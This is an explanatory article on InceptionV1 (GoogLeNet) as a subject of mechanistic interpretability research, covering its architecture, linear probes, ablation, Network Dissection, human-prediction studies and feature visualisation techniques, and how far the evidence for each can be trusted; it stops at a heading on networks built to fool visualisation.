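# Linear probes and InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) in the mechanistic interpretability of vision networks

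## What are InceptionV1, linear probes and causal interventions?

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described its design, which won that year's ImageNet image classification contest. GoogLeNet was the contest team's name, a homage to Yann LeCun's early network LeNet-5, while "Inception" alludes to the paper *Network in Network* and an internet meme about going deeper. Newer networks overtook it as a classifier long ago, but it became a standard network to study in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour through its internal parts and the computations connecting them. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes the attempt to reverse engineer this network as the field's original project.

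Much of the evidence about such a network comes from linear probes and causal interventions. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the network's internal values to test whether a property of the image can be easily read from them. In a causal intervention, a researcher deliberately changes the image or those internal values and measures the effect later in the network.

### From pixels to a class label

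The input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers (red, green and blue) at each position. A convolutional layer turns this grid of numbers into another grid using filters, which are small blocks of weights. In the first layer of InceptionV1, a filter covers 7×7 pixels in three colours, so it has 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies each of the 147 numbers under the filter by the corresponding weight, then adds up the products and a constant. It uses the same weights at every position. One filter's outputs across the image form a channel, and the first layer has 64 channels.

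A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, follows every convolution. It replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so a = max(0, z). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one linear operation, however many layers it had. The grid shrinks as the image passes through the network. The first layer places its filters at every second pixel, which gives a 112×112 grid. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each 3×3 window of a channel, again at every second position, which leaves a 56×56 grid. After the last module, the network averages each of its 1,024 channels over the whole grid. A final linear layer turns these averages into 1,000 class scores, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

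During training, an algorithm sets the weights by adjusting them step by step so that the probabilities fit the labels of example photographs. The ImageNet contest supplied about 1.2 million photographs for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the test. Each photograph has one correct label, and some classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

### Inside one Inception module

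Most of the network consists of nine Inception modules, which interpretability researchers call mixed3a to mixed5b. A module applies filters of several sizes side by side to the same input and stacks the results. The first one, mixed3a, receives 192 channels on a 28×28 grid and sends them down four branches:

- The 1×1 branch has 64 filters. A 1×1 filter has one weight per incoming channel, so it combines the 192 values at a single position and ignores the neighbours.
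- The 3×3 branch starts with 96 filters of size 1×1, which compress the 192 channels to 96. Then come 128 filters of size 3×3.
- The 5×5 branch compresses harder, from 192 channels to 16, before its 32 filters of size 5×5.
- The pooling branch takes the maximum over a 3×3 window around each position, moving one step at a time so that the grid keeps its size, and then applies 32 filters of size 1×1.

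The module concatenates the four outputs at each position, giving 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256 channels on the same 28×28 grid.

The compression steps save computation. Applied directly to 192 channels, the 32 large filters would need 32 × 5 × 5 × 192 = 153,600 weights. Reducing the input to 16 channels first takes 3,072 weights, and the large filters then need 12,800, for a total of 15,872, or about a tenth as many. Without compression, the pooling branch would pass on all 192 channels, increasing the module's output from 256 channels to 416, all of which the next module would have to process. Mixed3a has about 163,000 weights in total. Multiplying that by the 784 positions of the grid gives the 128 million operations that Szegedy and colleagues list for the module.

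Szegedy and colleagues took the idea for the branches from a theoretical result about sparse networks, which suggested building each layer from groups of units whose outputs correlate. They expected most of these groups to cover a single spot in the image and fewer to spread over larger patches, so they used many small filters and a few large ones. But they chose the exact sizes for convenience, and they warned that the network's success might not be due to the principles behind it. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), criticised the original for not clearly explaining what had led to its design decisions. There is therefore little reason to treat the layout as a theory of vision, and any specialisation in a branch comes from training.

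The sizes below are the published ones.

| Layer | Operation | Grid | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 convolution | 112×112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 convolution | 56×56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 convolution | 56×56 | 192 |
| mixed3a | Inception module | 28×28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | Inception module | 28×28 | 480 |
| mixed4a, 4b, 4c | Inception modules | 14×14 | 512 each |
| mixed4d | Inception module | 14×14 | 528 |
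| mixed4e | Inception module | 14×14 | 832 |
| mixed5a | Inception module | 7×7 | 832 |
| mixed5b | Inception module | 7×7 | 1,024 |

The 22 layers usually counted in InceptionV1 are three convolutions, nine modules that are each two layers deep, and the final linear layer. Training also used two auxiliary classifiers, attached to mixed4a and mixed4d, which are not part of the finished network.

### The 2014 result

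The contest ranked entries by top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label is missing from the network's five best guesses. Szegedy and colleagues won with 6.67%, compared with 16.4% for the 2012 winner when it used no outside data. To get this result, they trained seven versions of the network, one wider than the rest, ran each on 144 overlapping crops of every photograph (four scales, three squares per scale, six crops per square, each with its mirror image), and averaged the resulting 1,008 sets of probabilities.

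A single InceptionV1 network given one crop of each validation image had a top-5 error of 10.07%. Using more crops alone reduced the error to 7.89%, and using more networks alone reduced it to 8.09%. The 10.07% figure is the relevant one for interpretability research, because researchers normally study a single network with a single version of each image.

### Units, activation vectors and directions

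A unit, which many papers call a neuron, is one channel of a layer, treated as a detector that the layer applies at every position. Researchers refer to units by layer and number. For example, when OpenAI introduced Microscope, a website that displays the units of several vision networks, it described a researcher who suspects that unit 447 of mixed4c is a car detector built from a wheel detector and a window detector in mixed4b.

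An activation vector is the list of all units' values at one layer and one position. For a single photograph, the layer mixed3a produces 784 such vectors, each with 256 entries. A direction assigns a weight to every unit in the layer, and the strength of a direction d in an activation vector h is the weighted sum h·d. The simplest direction is a single unit, with weight one on that unit and zero on the rest. Directions matter because some units respond to several unrelated things, so a combination of units may match a property of the image better than any single unit does.

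### Two experiments

To build a linear probe, a researcher runs photographs labelled, for example, "striped" or "not striped" through the network and records the activations h at one layer. The network's weights stay frozen. The researcher then fits a linear classifier to these activations by finding a direction w and a constant b such that the score w·h + b is positive for striped images and negative for the others. The probe is tested by measuring its accuracy on photographs that were not used to fit it. "A probe at mixed4c" can mean a classifier on activations averaged over the grid, which has 512 weights, or one that keeps all 14×14 positions separate, which has 100,352. The final layer of InceptionV1 is also a linear classifier on averaged activations but, unlike a probe, it was trained together with the layers beneath it and so helped shape them.

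In a causal intervention, the researcher changes either the input, for instance by painting over the wheels of a car, or the activations at an intermediate layer. To change activations, the researcher records the activations h at a layer, replaces them with altered values h′, runs the remaining layers g, and compares g(h′) with g(h). Ablation is an intervention that removes a unit or a direction. Ablating a unit usually means setting its value to zero or to its average over many images. Ablating a direction d of length one means subtracting the component of h along d, so that h′ = h − (h·d)d. To test the suspected car detector, one could set unit 447 to zero at all 196 positions of mixed4c and measure how far the scores of the car classes fall, and whether they fall further than when some other unit is removed.

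Probing tests whether a simple classifier can predict a property from the activations at a given point, and intervening tests whether changing those activations changes the output. The two results can differ. Photographs of cars tend to have roads in them, so a probe for roads might do very well at mixed4c even if the later layers didn't use that information to recognise a car. Removing a unit may also shift the output a good deal when nobody has a label for what the unit responds to, and therefore nothing to train a probe on.

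### Which InceptionV1?

Several networks share the name Inception. The 2015 follow-up paper describes Inception v3, a different architecture. Even "InceptionV1" refers to more than one network, so a claim about unit 447 only makes sense for one particular set of weights.

Much of the interpretability work appeared in Distill, an online journal, and used weights that Google had trained and released for its TensorFlow software. The names varied even there. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* calls the network GoogLeNet and its modules 3a to 5b, where later articles have InceptionV1 and mixed3a to mixed5b. This network has real 5×5 filters. It also uses local response normalisation, an older technique that damps a channel's value when neighbouring channels are strongly active at the same position. In the form that PyTorch's *LocalResponseNorm* documents, the value a of channel c becomes

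b_c = a_c × (k + (α/n) × Σ a²)^(−β)

where the sum runs over about n neighbouring channels and k, α and β are fixed settings.

The version most people are likely to download today comes with PyTorch, a widely used programming library, and differs from the 2014 design in several ways. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet*, the filters in the "5×5" branch are 3×3, a known bug according to a comment in the code. There is no local response normalisation. Instead, each convolution has batch normalisation, a later technique that rescales every channel using statistics from the training data. The last max pooling step uses a 2×2 window instead of 3×3.

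The current documentation attributes the weights to the original paper, but according to a comment in an earlier edition of the PyTorch file, they came from TensorFlow. This fits the code of TF-Slim, a later reimplementation by TensorFlow (2016), which has the same 3×3 filters in the same place. The accuracies are also consistent with this. The PyTorch weights get 69.778% of first guesses right, and the TensorFlow weights distributed by OpenVINO, a toolkit for running trained networks, get 69.81%. Most likely the PyTorch network descends from TF-Slim and has no direct connection to the weights in the Distill articles. This matters a lot for some questions, such as those about curve detectors, which are perhaps the best understood units in the Distill network. They cluster in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, where the PyTorch version has smaller filters.

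The mix-up does not show up in accuracy, because the PyTorch version has a top-5 error of 10.47%, close to the 10.07% reported in 2014. The layer names can also cause confusion. TensorFlow starts counting at the pooling layer before each group of modules, which shifts the letters by one, so its Mixed_3b is Distill's mixed3a and its Mixed_5b is Distill's mixed5a.

Gorton used Lucent, a PyTorch library that includes a port of the Distill network, and checked the port against the TensorFlow original. The port had introduced small differences in the local response normalisation, which Gorton reports "significantly modify model behaviour". The report is a footnote without measurements, so the size of the effect on any given unit is unknown. Such an error could spread through the network, though. In the copy of GoogLeNet that MIT's AI laboratory, CSAIL, distributes for its own interpretability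 research, one of these normalisation steps comes just before the pooling layer that feeds the first Inception module, so all nine modules depend on its output. Gorton submitted a correction to Lucent. Experiments on the uncorrected port used the right weights and unit numbers, but the activations they recorded differed slightly from those of the network in the Distill articles.

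## Why did interpretability researchers settle on InceptionV1?

Researchers at Google began using InceptionV1's internal layers to generate images within a year of its publication, and the same people kept using the network for the next five years. They said that its units seemed unusually easy to interpret and that there were few enough of them for a group to study one by one. Measurements by other research groups only partly support the claim that its units are easier to interpret than those of other networks.

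### From DeepDream to the Circuits thread

The work started with *Inceptionism* (June 2015), a blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka of Google. They started from random noise and gradually changed it to raise a network's score for a class such as "banana", with a constraint that kept neighbouring pixels similar, as they are in photographs. When they did this for dumbbells, the dumbbells came out with muscular arms attached, perhaps because someone was holding the dumbbell in every training image. In another version, they started from an ordinary photograph, picked a layer and amplified whatever that layer already responded to. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more birdlike with every pass. They named the technique Inceptionism after the Inception architecture.

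Two weeks later they released their code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), which gave the technique its lasting name. The accompanying notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, loads an ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet from the model collection of Caffe, a programming library of the time. Users could load other networks instead, and many of the pictures in the original post came from a GoogLeNet that MIT had trained to recognise places. So even in 2015, people were using the name GoogLeNet for several sets of weights.

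DeepDream simultaneously amplifies everything a layer responds to. Two years later, *Feature Visualization* applied the same idea to single units. Its appendix shows a picture for every unit from mixed3a to mixed5b. It recommends starting with mixed4c, which has units for palm trees, for houses and for dogs on leashes, and many for wheels.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) then combined these pictures with estimates of how much each unit contributed to the network's answer. For a photograph of a Labrador, a reader could see that a unit for floppy ears was active and raised the score for "Labrador retriever". The team released Lucid, a library for making such pictures, alongside the article, with notebooks that ran in a web browser. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced the article and the library in a blog post with the same title as the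 article, and described the work as a continuation of the research behind DeepDream.

Google next worked with OpenAI on *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which maps the range of things a whole layer responds to, again in InceptionV1. In March 2020 the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in Distill, opened with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). Olah and his five co-authors were all at OpenAI by then. They proposed to treat every unit, and even every weight, as worth investigating, and took their examples from InceptionV1 "for now".

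### Stated reasons and likely ones

The 2018 article uses GoogLeNet "because its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful". Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues did not know why, and wrote that they were looking into it. Their method needed such neurons because it replaces a neuron's activation value with a picture of what the neuron responds to, which only helps if the neuron responds to roughly the same thing in every photograph.

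The argument about size comes from the introduction to Distill's Circuits thread (2020), which describes the network as having around 10,000 neurons, "still on a scale that a group effort could attack". The layers in the table above have only about 5,800 units in total, so the larger figure presumably includes channels inside the modules and perhaps the output classes. Either count makes the project feasible, but size alone doesn't explain the choice of InceptionV1. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, has 1,376 units in its five convolutional layers, though large fully connected layers follow them.

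Several other things probably mattered too, although none of the articles lists them as reasons. InceptionV1 came largely from Google, where the people who made DeepDream also worked. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* has nine authors, six of whom worked there. The trained weights were public, and Lucid used the network in its example notebooks. From 2017, anyone who found an interesting unit could look up its picture in the appendix, so each new study took less work than starting again on another network.

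Accumulated work on InceptionV1 seems the best explanation for its use in later years. Olah and colleagues acknowledge in *Zoom In* that all their work on the network is indebted to Mordvintsev's early explorations. The Google connection may account for the choice in 2015, but it can't explain why researchers at OpenAI kept the network in 2020. Lucid can't explain that either, because it worked with 27 vision models from version 0.3 onward.

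In 2018 Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues listed three checks they had made to support the claim that the units were unusually meaningful. They generated pictures without a second network trained to make images look realistic, so whatever appeared in a picture was there because it activated the unit. They looked at photographs that activated a unit weakly as well as strongly. They also generated several deliberately different pictures per unit, to catch any unit that responded to more than one thing. Some units were very specific. For example, the network has several floppy-ear detectors that seem to differ in how droopy and how long the ears are.

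The same checks also turned up units that responded to mixtures, such as cats and cars. According to the 2017 appendix, units that react to several unrelated things start to appear at mixed4d, and by mixed5b units no longer seem to correspond to meaningful ideas. The good impression of InceptionV1's units therefore came mostly from the middle of the network. All three checks were done only on InceptionV1, so they can support the claim that many of its units are meaningful, but showing that they are unusually meaningful would require the same measurement on other networks.

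### Scoring units against labelled images

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) had already scored units automatically by comparing them with images in which people had outlined and named the contents. Their dataset, Broden, covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts of objects, whole objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark which pixels belong to them.

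The method scores a unit in four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's value at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge the unit's grid of values to the size of the labelled image, and mark the pixels where it is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept by the number that are either marked or labelled, adding up over all images.

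The result is called intersection over union, or IoU. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "wheel" covers 1,500, and 100 pixels are in both. The IoU is 100 / (1,000 + 1,500 − 100), or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a wheel detector even though 90% of what it marks is outside the wheel label. Using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking.

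Bau and colleagues compare whole layers by their number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects. Ten units that all detect dogs therefore add only one to the count.

They also checked the labels with human raters, using an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. For units that people had been able to describe, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The method is therefore much better at labeling objects than the simple patterns that early layers respond to. It also misses any concept that Broden has no label for, such as curves at a particular angle, so it would probably give low scores to InceptionV1's curve detectors.

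*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, ranks five architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. A wide layer has more chances to match a concept, so Zhou and colleagues also divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units. VGG had the highest ratio. Its last convolutional layer covered more concepts than GoogLeNet's with half as many units (512 compared with 1,024).

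InceptionV1 was not unusual on this measure, except that it did rather badly for its width. But the comparison used its last convolutional layer, mixed5b, where one would expect it to do worst, since *Feature Visualization* found few meaningful units there. The enthusiasm in Distill was about layers such as mixed4c. Zhou and colleagues also trained the networks from scratch, so their GoogLeNet had different weights from the one in the Distill articles. The ranking is a reason to doubt that the architecture as a whole is special, but it doesn't show whether the middle layers are.

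The number of detectors depended on training as well as architecture. Networks trained to classify places had more unique detectors than networks trained to classify objects, probably because a scene contains many objects and recognising them helps to classify it. Changing only the random starting weights made little difference. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet reduced the number of detectors considerably. Zhou and colleagues suspect that rescaling the units in this way makes it easier for training to mix them together.

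The 2014 design of InceptionV1 has no batch normalisation, but this can't fully explain its reputation, because ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalisation and ranked highest. Still, the AlexNet result is a good reason not to assume that the units of the PyTorch version, which has batch normalisation, are as readable as those in Distill.

### Are single units better than random directions?

Choosing a network for its readable units makes sense only if individual units are worth inspecting. A few years earlier, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had presented evidence against this. Szegedy, who later led the design of InceptionV1, and his colleagues first tested a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits. For each of several units, they collected the images that activated it most. One unit's images all had a straight diagonal stroke,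 and another's had a round stroke at the upper left. They then did the same for random directions, drawing the weight on each unit at random, and these images also seemed to have something in common. The researchers concluded that single units were no better than random directions for inspecting what a layer represents.

If that were right, a picture of unit 447 would be no more informative than a picture of a random mixture of 512 units. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places. They applied a random rotation Q to the activation vectors, replacing each vector h with Qh, so that each new axis was a random combination of the old units. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it loses no information, and the next layer can undo it exactly by applying the inverse. If meaningful directions were everywhere, the rotated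 axes should match about as many concepts as the original units did.

The full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on places and on ImageNet, and found a drop in both.

They also confirmed that the rotation did not harm classification. Starting from an AlexNet with 50.3% accuracy, they froze the lower layers and retrained the top ones. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with rotated ones. So two networks can have nearly the same accuracy but differ greatly in how readable their units are.

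For example, suppose one unit responds to dogs and another to wheels, and a 45-degree rotation replaces the first with 0.71 × dog + 0.71 × wheel. The new axis responds to both, so it matches neither label well. But if dogs produce larger values than wheels, the images that activate it most will all show dogs, and a person who looks only at those images will call it a dog detector.

Much of the disagreement probably arises because the 2013 study judged directions by their top images, while Network Dissection scores them over a whole dataset. Zhou and colleagues show how the two methods can give different results, with a combination of units whose top images consistently show heads but whose IoU over the full dataset is lower than that of a single head unit. The studies also used different networks and images, and a digit recogniser may behave differently from a network that classifies photographs.

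The evidence for InceptionV1 itself is less formal. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert report that random directions in the network often seem interpretable, but less often than single units. They give no counts, and they picked the random directions in their illustrations by hand. Their impression fits the AlexNet result, and together the two make a fairly strong case for starting with single units.

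However, this argument counts only against random directions. A direction found by deliberate search could match a concept better than any unit, and the existence of units that respond to several different things suggests that some directions do. For example, unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Feature Visualization* already concluded from this unit that neurons may not be the right parts to study.

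### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

Network Dissection can only detect concepts on its list. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, avoided this limit by testing people. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it as little as possible, then picked which of two new photographs activated it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, but someone who understands what the unit responds to should choose correctly, whether or not there is a word for it.

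The experiment covered nine networks, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Zimmermann and colleagues drew 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit, collecting more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 participants in total. They had reason to expect the newer networks to be easier to interpret, because a larger network has more units, so fewer units should have to serve several purposes, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

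People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks when the examples were photographs. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. The newest designs in the test, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT, scored lower than GoogLeNet, but most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to about 85%, but the more accurate networks were no easier to interpret.

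Zimmermann and colleagues also ran the test with generated pictures instead of photographs. They left out the transformers because they found no method they trusted for generating the pictures. In every network tested, the generated pictures helped people less than photographs did. GoogLeNet stood out more in this version of the test. It was the only network that a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images did not significantly outperform.

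That comparison may favour GoogLeNet, though, because researchers had developed the picture-making method mostly on GoogLeNet and chosen settings to suit it. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the most important settings for each network, but they could not redo every design choice. They also took units only from the ends of the Inception modules in GoogLeNet, as earlier studies had done, but included layers inside the blocks of the other convolutional networks.

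This result is better for InceptionV1 than Network Dissection's, but the two are compatible. Network Dissection counts named concepts in the last layer, while the 2023 comparison tests whether people can recognise a pattern, named or not, in units from all the modules. A unit for a texture that has no name would fail the first test but could pass the second. The results suggest that InceptionV1's units are about as readable as those of any network in the 2023 comparison. The claim that they are "unusually" meaningful is harder to defend, since most of the other networks did about as well with photographs.

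The 80% also comes from relatively easy questions. Each paired one of the photographs that activated the unit most with one of those that activated it least. When Zimmermann and colleagues used photographs with less extreme activations, performance fell sharply. People could often tell what activated a unit most strongly without being able to predict how it would respond to ordinary images.

### The cost of choosing a readable network

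If researchers pick a network because its units look meaningful, and then use it to estimate how meaningful units are in neural networks generally, the estimate will tend to be too high, just as a health survey that recruited people at a gym would overestimate the health of the public. The visualization methods make this bias worse, because researchers improved them by trying them on InceptionV1 and judged InceptionV1 partly by the resulting images. Another network might look less readable only because nobody has spent years adjusting the methods to it.

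In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues suspected that similar features form in many networks, and they had seen a few simple ones recur, but they called their evidence anecdotal. If they were wrong, they wrote, researchers might have to focus on a handful of socially important models and "hope they stop changing every year". InceptionV1 would be an odd choice for that, since its practical importance had faded well before 2020.

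How much this matters depends on the kind of claim. Claims about frequency, such as "most units are understandable", are the most likely to fail if the network is unusual. *Zoom In* makes a claim of this kind when it reports the belief, formed over thousands of hours of study, that the typical unit, or in some cases another direction, can be understood. Existence claims are safer. If someone shows that one set of weights builds a car detector out of wheels and windows, then a trained network can work that way, even if that network is unusual.

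Failures may even be stronger evidence in a network that researchers picked for the clarity of its units. Unit 55 mixes cats and cars even in this network, so there is little reason to expect a network picked at random to be free of such mixtures.

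## How does feature visualisation work, and can its images be trusted?

Feature visualisation keeps a trained network's weights fixed, computes how a chosen unit's activation changes with each pixel of an input image, and adjusts the pixels to increase that activation. After many such steps, random noise turns into an image that activates the unit strongly. Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and the Distill pictures of InceptionV1 use a version from 2017. These pictures help people predict what activates a unit, but photographs help at least as much, and researchers can build a network whose pictures are completely misleading.

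### Following the gradient

Let f(x) be the activation to increase, as a function of the image x. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update rule as

x ← x + η × ∂f/∂x

where η is the step size. For InceptionV1, the gradient ∂f/∂x has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 entries, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. The function has many separate peaks. The procedure climbs one of them, which may not be the highest, and different starting noise can lead to a different image.

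The choice of f determines what the image shows. Write a_c(i, j) for the value of unit c at position (i, j) of a layer, and z_k for the score of class k before softmax. *Feature Visualization* lists these objectives:

| Target | Quantity to increase |
|---|---|
| One unit at one position ("neuron") | a_c(i, j) |
| One unit at all positions ("channel") | Σ a_c(i, j) over all positions |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ a_c(i, j)² over all positions and units |
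| A class, before softmax (its "logit") | z_k |
| A class, after softmax | the probability of class k |

Most published pictures use the channel objective. The DeepDream objective squares each unit's activation, a, which makes the method exaggerate whatever is already in a photograph. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so a unit with an activation of 10 has ten times the weight of a unit with an activation of 1.

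Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better images of a class by maximising its score before softmax than by maximising its probability. The usual explanation is that optimisation can raise the probability by making other classes less likely, without making the image look more like the target class. For example, if two classes both have a score of 5 and all others are negligible, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering one score to 0 raises the other class's probability to 99.3%. Olah and colleagues also considered another explanation, that softmax simply makes the optimisation harder.

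### Why the plain version produces noise

The procedure as described produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit strongly. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes chosen to make a network misclassify them.

Olah and his co-authors did not fully understand where the patterns come from, but they suspected that layers which skip positions are an important cause. The first layer of InceptionV1 places a 7×7 filter at every second pixel. Along one row, even-numbered pixels fall under four placements of the filter and odd-numbered pixels under three. In two dimensions, a pixel can therefore fall under 16, 12 or 9 placements, and its gradient is a sum of that many terms. Neighbouring pixels get systematically different gradients, which produce a checkerboard pattern in the image. Max pooling makes this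 worse because it passes the gradient back only to the position with the largest value.

One remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at every step, but this also weakens real edges. Another allows only images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate, but the picture then partly reflects that network. The 2017 method relies mainly on two other techniques.

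The first is to describe the image by its Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes, and each coefficient c sets the strength of one wave. In photographs, the fine waves are much weaker than the broad ones. The method therefore multiplies each coefficient by a scale s, which is small for fine waves, so that coefficients of equal size produce roughly the mix found in photographs. If g is the gradient with respect to a wave's strength in the image, the gradient with respect to c is s × g. A step of plain gradient ascent with step size η then changes the wave's strength by η × s² × g. For the same g, a wave with a tenth of the scale changes a hundred times more slowly. Fine detail can still appear, but only if the gradient points towards it over many steps.

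The three colour channels need similar treatment because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. The method measures these correlations in the training images and optimises in a colour space where the channels are uncorrelated. In principle, changing coordinates leaves the peaks of f where they were and only affects which one the procedure reaches and how fast. Olah and his co-authors couldn't tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also steers it towards smoother images.

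The second technique shifts the image slightly before each step. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the filter placements fails when the image shifts by one pixel, so its gradients partly cancel over many steps, whereas the gradients for an eye or a curve mostly point in similar directions and add up.

The 2017 article ran 2,560 steps of Adam, a common optimisation algorithm that adapts the step size for each coefficient, with a learning rate of 0.05. At every step it applied these operations in order:

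1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Scale it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

### Several pictures of one unit

A single optimised image shows one way to activate a unit, and there may be others. The image for unit 143 of mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. To find out whether the eyes mattered, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images at once and added a term that rewards differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, but they all had the texture of fur. Photographs supported the view that the unit responds to more than dogs' heads, since one that activated it showed a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

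The diversity term compares images using a table of which channels are active together. For each image, entry G_cd of the table is the sum of a_c(i, j) × a_d(i, j) over all positions, where a_c(i, j) is the activation of channel c at position (i, j). The table captures the image's textures but not where they are. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between two images' tables, summed over all pairs of images, so it rises as the tables become less alike.

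The diverse images for unit 55 of mixed4e show cats, foxes and car bodies. Someone with only one image might have called the unit a cat detector. But a diversity term can also add things unrelated to the unit, such as the stray eyes Olah and his co-authors noticed, because it rewards any difference between images. They also found that the term splits a unit's responses in unnatural ways, such as mixing footballs with golf and tennis balls in one image where a person would keep them apart.

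### Do the pictures show causes?

Searching a dataset for the photographs that activate a unit most is much simpler than optimising an image. But *Feature Visualization* argues that optimisation separates the causes of a response from things that only occur alongside them. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a unit needs. Optimisation starts from noise and should add the face only if the face increases the activation.

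"Cause" here means a cause of the unit's response. Arms are not part of a dumbbell, but the arms in the 2015 dumbbell images may well have raised the network's dumbbell score. If they did, the method would have succeeded in revealing something the network responds to.

The way these images are made gives two reasons to doubt them. The techniques that suppress noise also shape the image, so some of what it shows may come from them rather than from the unit. And the image shows only what activates the unit most, which may differ from what activates it moderately.

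Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested how much feature visualisations help people predict what activates a unit. Participants saw example images for a unit and picked which of two new photographs activates it more, a task much like the one in the 2023 comparison of nine networks. All the units came from InceptionV1, and the examples were either synthetic images made with the 2017 method or ImageNet photographs.

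In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic pictures and 92% with photographs. Without any examples, they did little better than guessing. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the scores were 72% with synthetic pictures and 91% with photographs. When people saw only one example image, they scored 64% with synthetic pictures and 73% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. There was no significant difference between units picked at random and units picked because their synthetic pictures looked clear, which weakens the suspicion that these pictures only work for hand-picked units.

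The comparison may have unfairly favoured photographs, because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that this is the right test because people want to understand how a network handles photographs. That is a good answer if the question is how useful the images are, but the experiment doesn't show whether people understand what causes a unit to respond. Someone who wrongly believes that a unit responds to dogs' faces, when it needs only the eyes, will still pick the right photograph nearly every time.

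A follow-up experiment addressed this by changing the images. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took photographs that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of each. One had a 90×90-pixel square covering the spot where it reduced the activation most, and the other had the square where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more. If feature visualisations show what causes a unit to activate, people who have seen them should be able to tell which part of the photograph matters.

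The study recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 250 who passed its quality checks, 50 for each type of example. Two of the researchers also did the whole task. The units came from nine layers of InceptionV1.

| Examples shown | Correct choices (online participants) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, with or without blurring or synthetic pictures | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

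Only the condition without examples differed significantly from the rest. The two researchers did 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so lack of effort or expertise can't explain the low scores. Simple rules that ignore the unit came close to these scores. Always choosing the version that left the main object visible scored 63%, as did always choosing the one whose square covered the less varied part of the photograph.

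Each square covered about 16% of a 224×224 image, so it could rarely hide an eye without also hiding part of the face around it. Someone who knew very precisely what a unit responds to would have had little chance to use that knowledge. The experiment also doesn't show whether the pictures lack causal information or people fail to extract it. Still, it was designed to reveal the specific advantage claimed for optimisation, and the optimised images showed no advantage over photographs.

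### Building a network that fools the method

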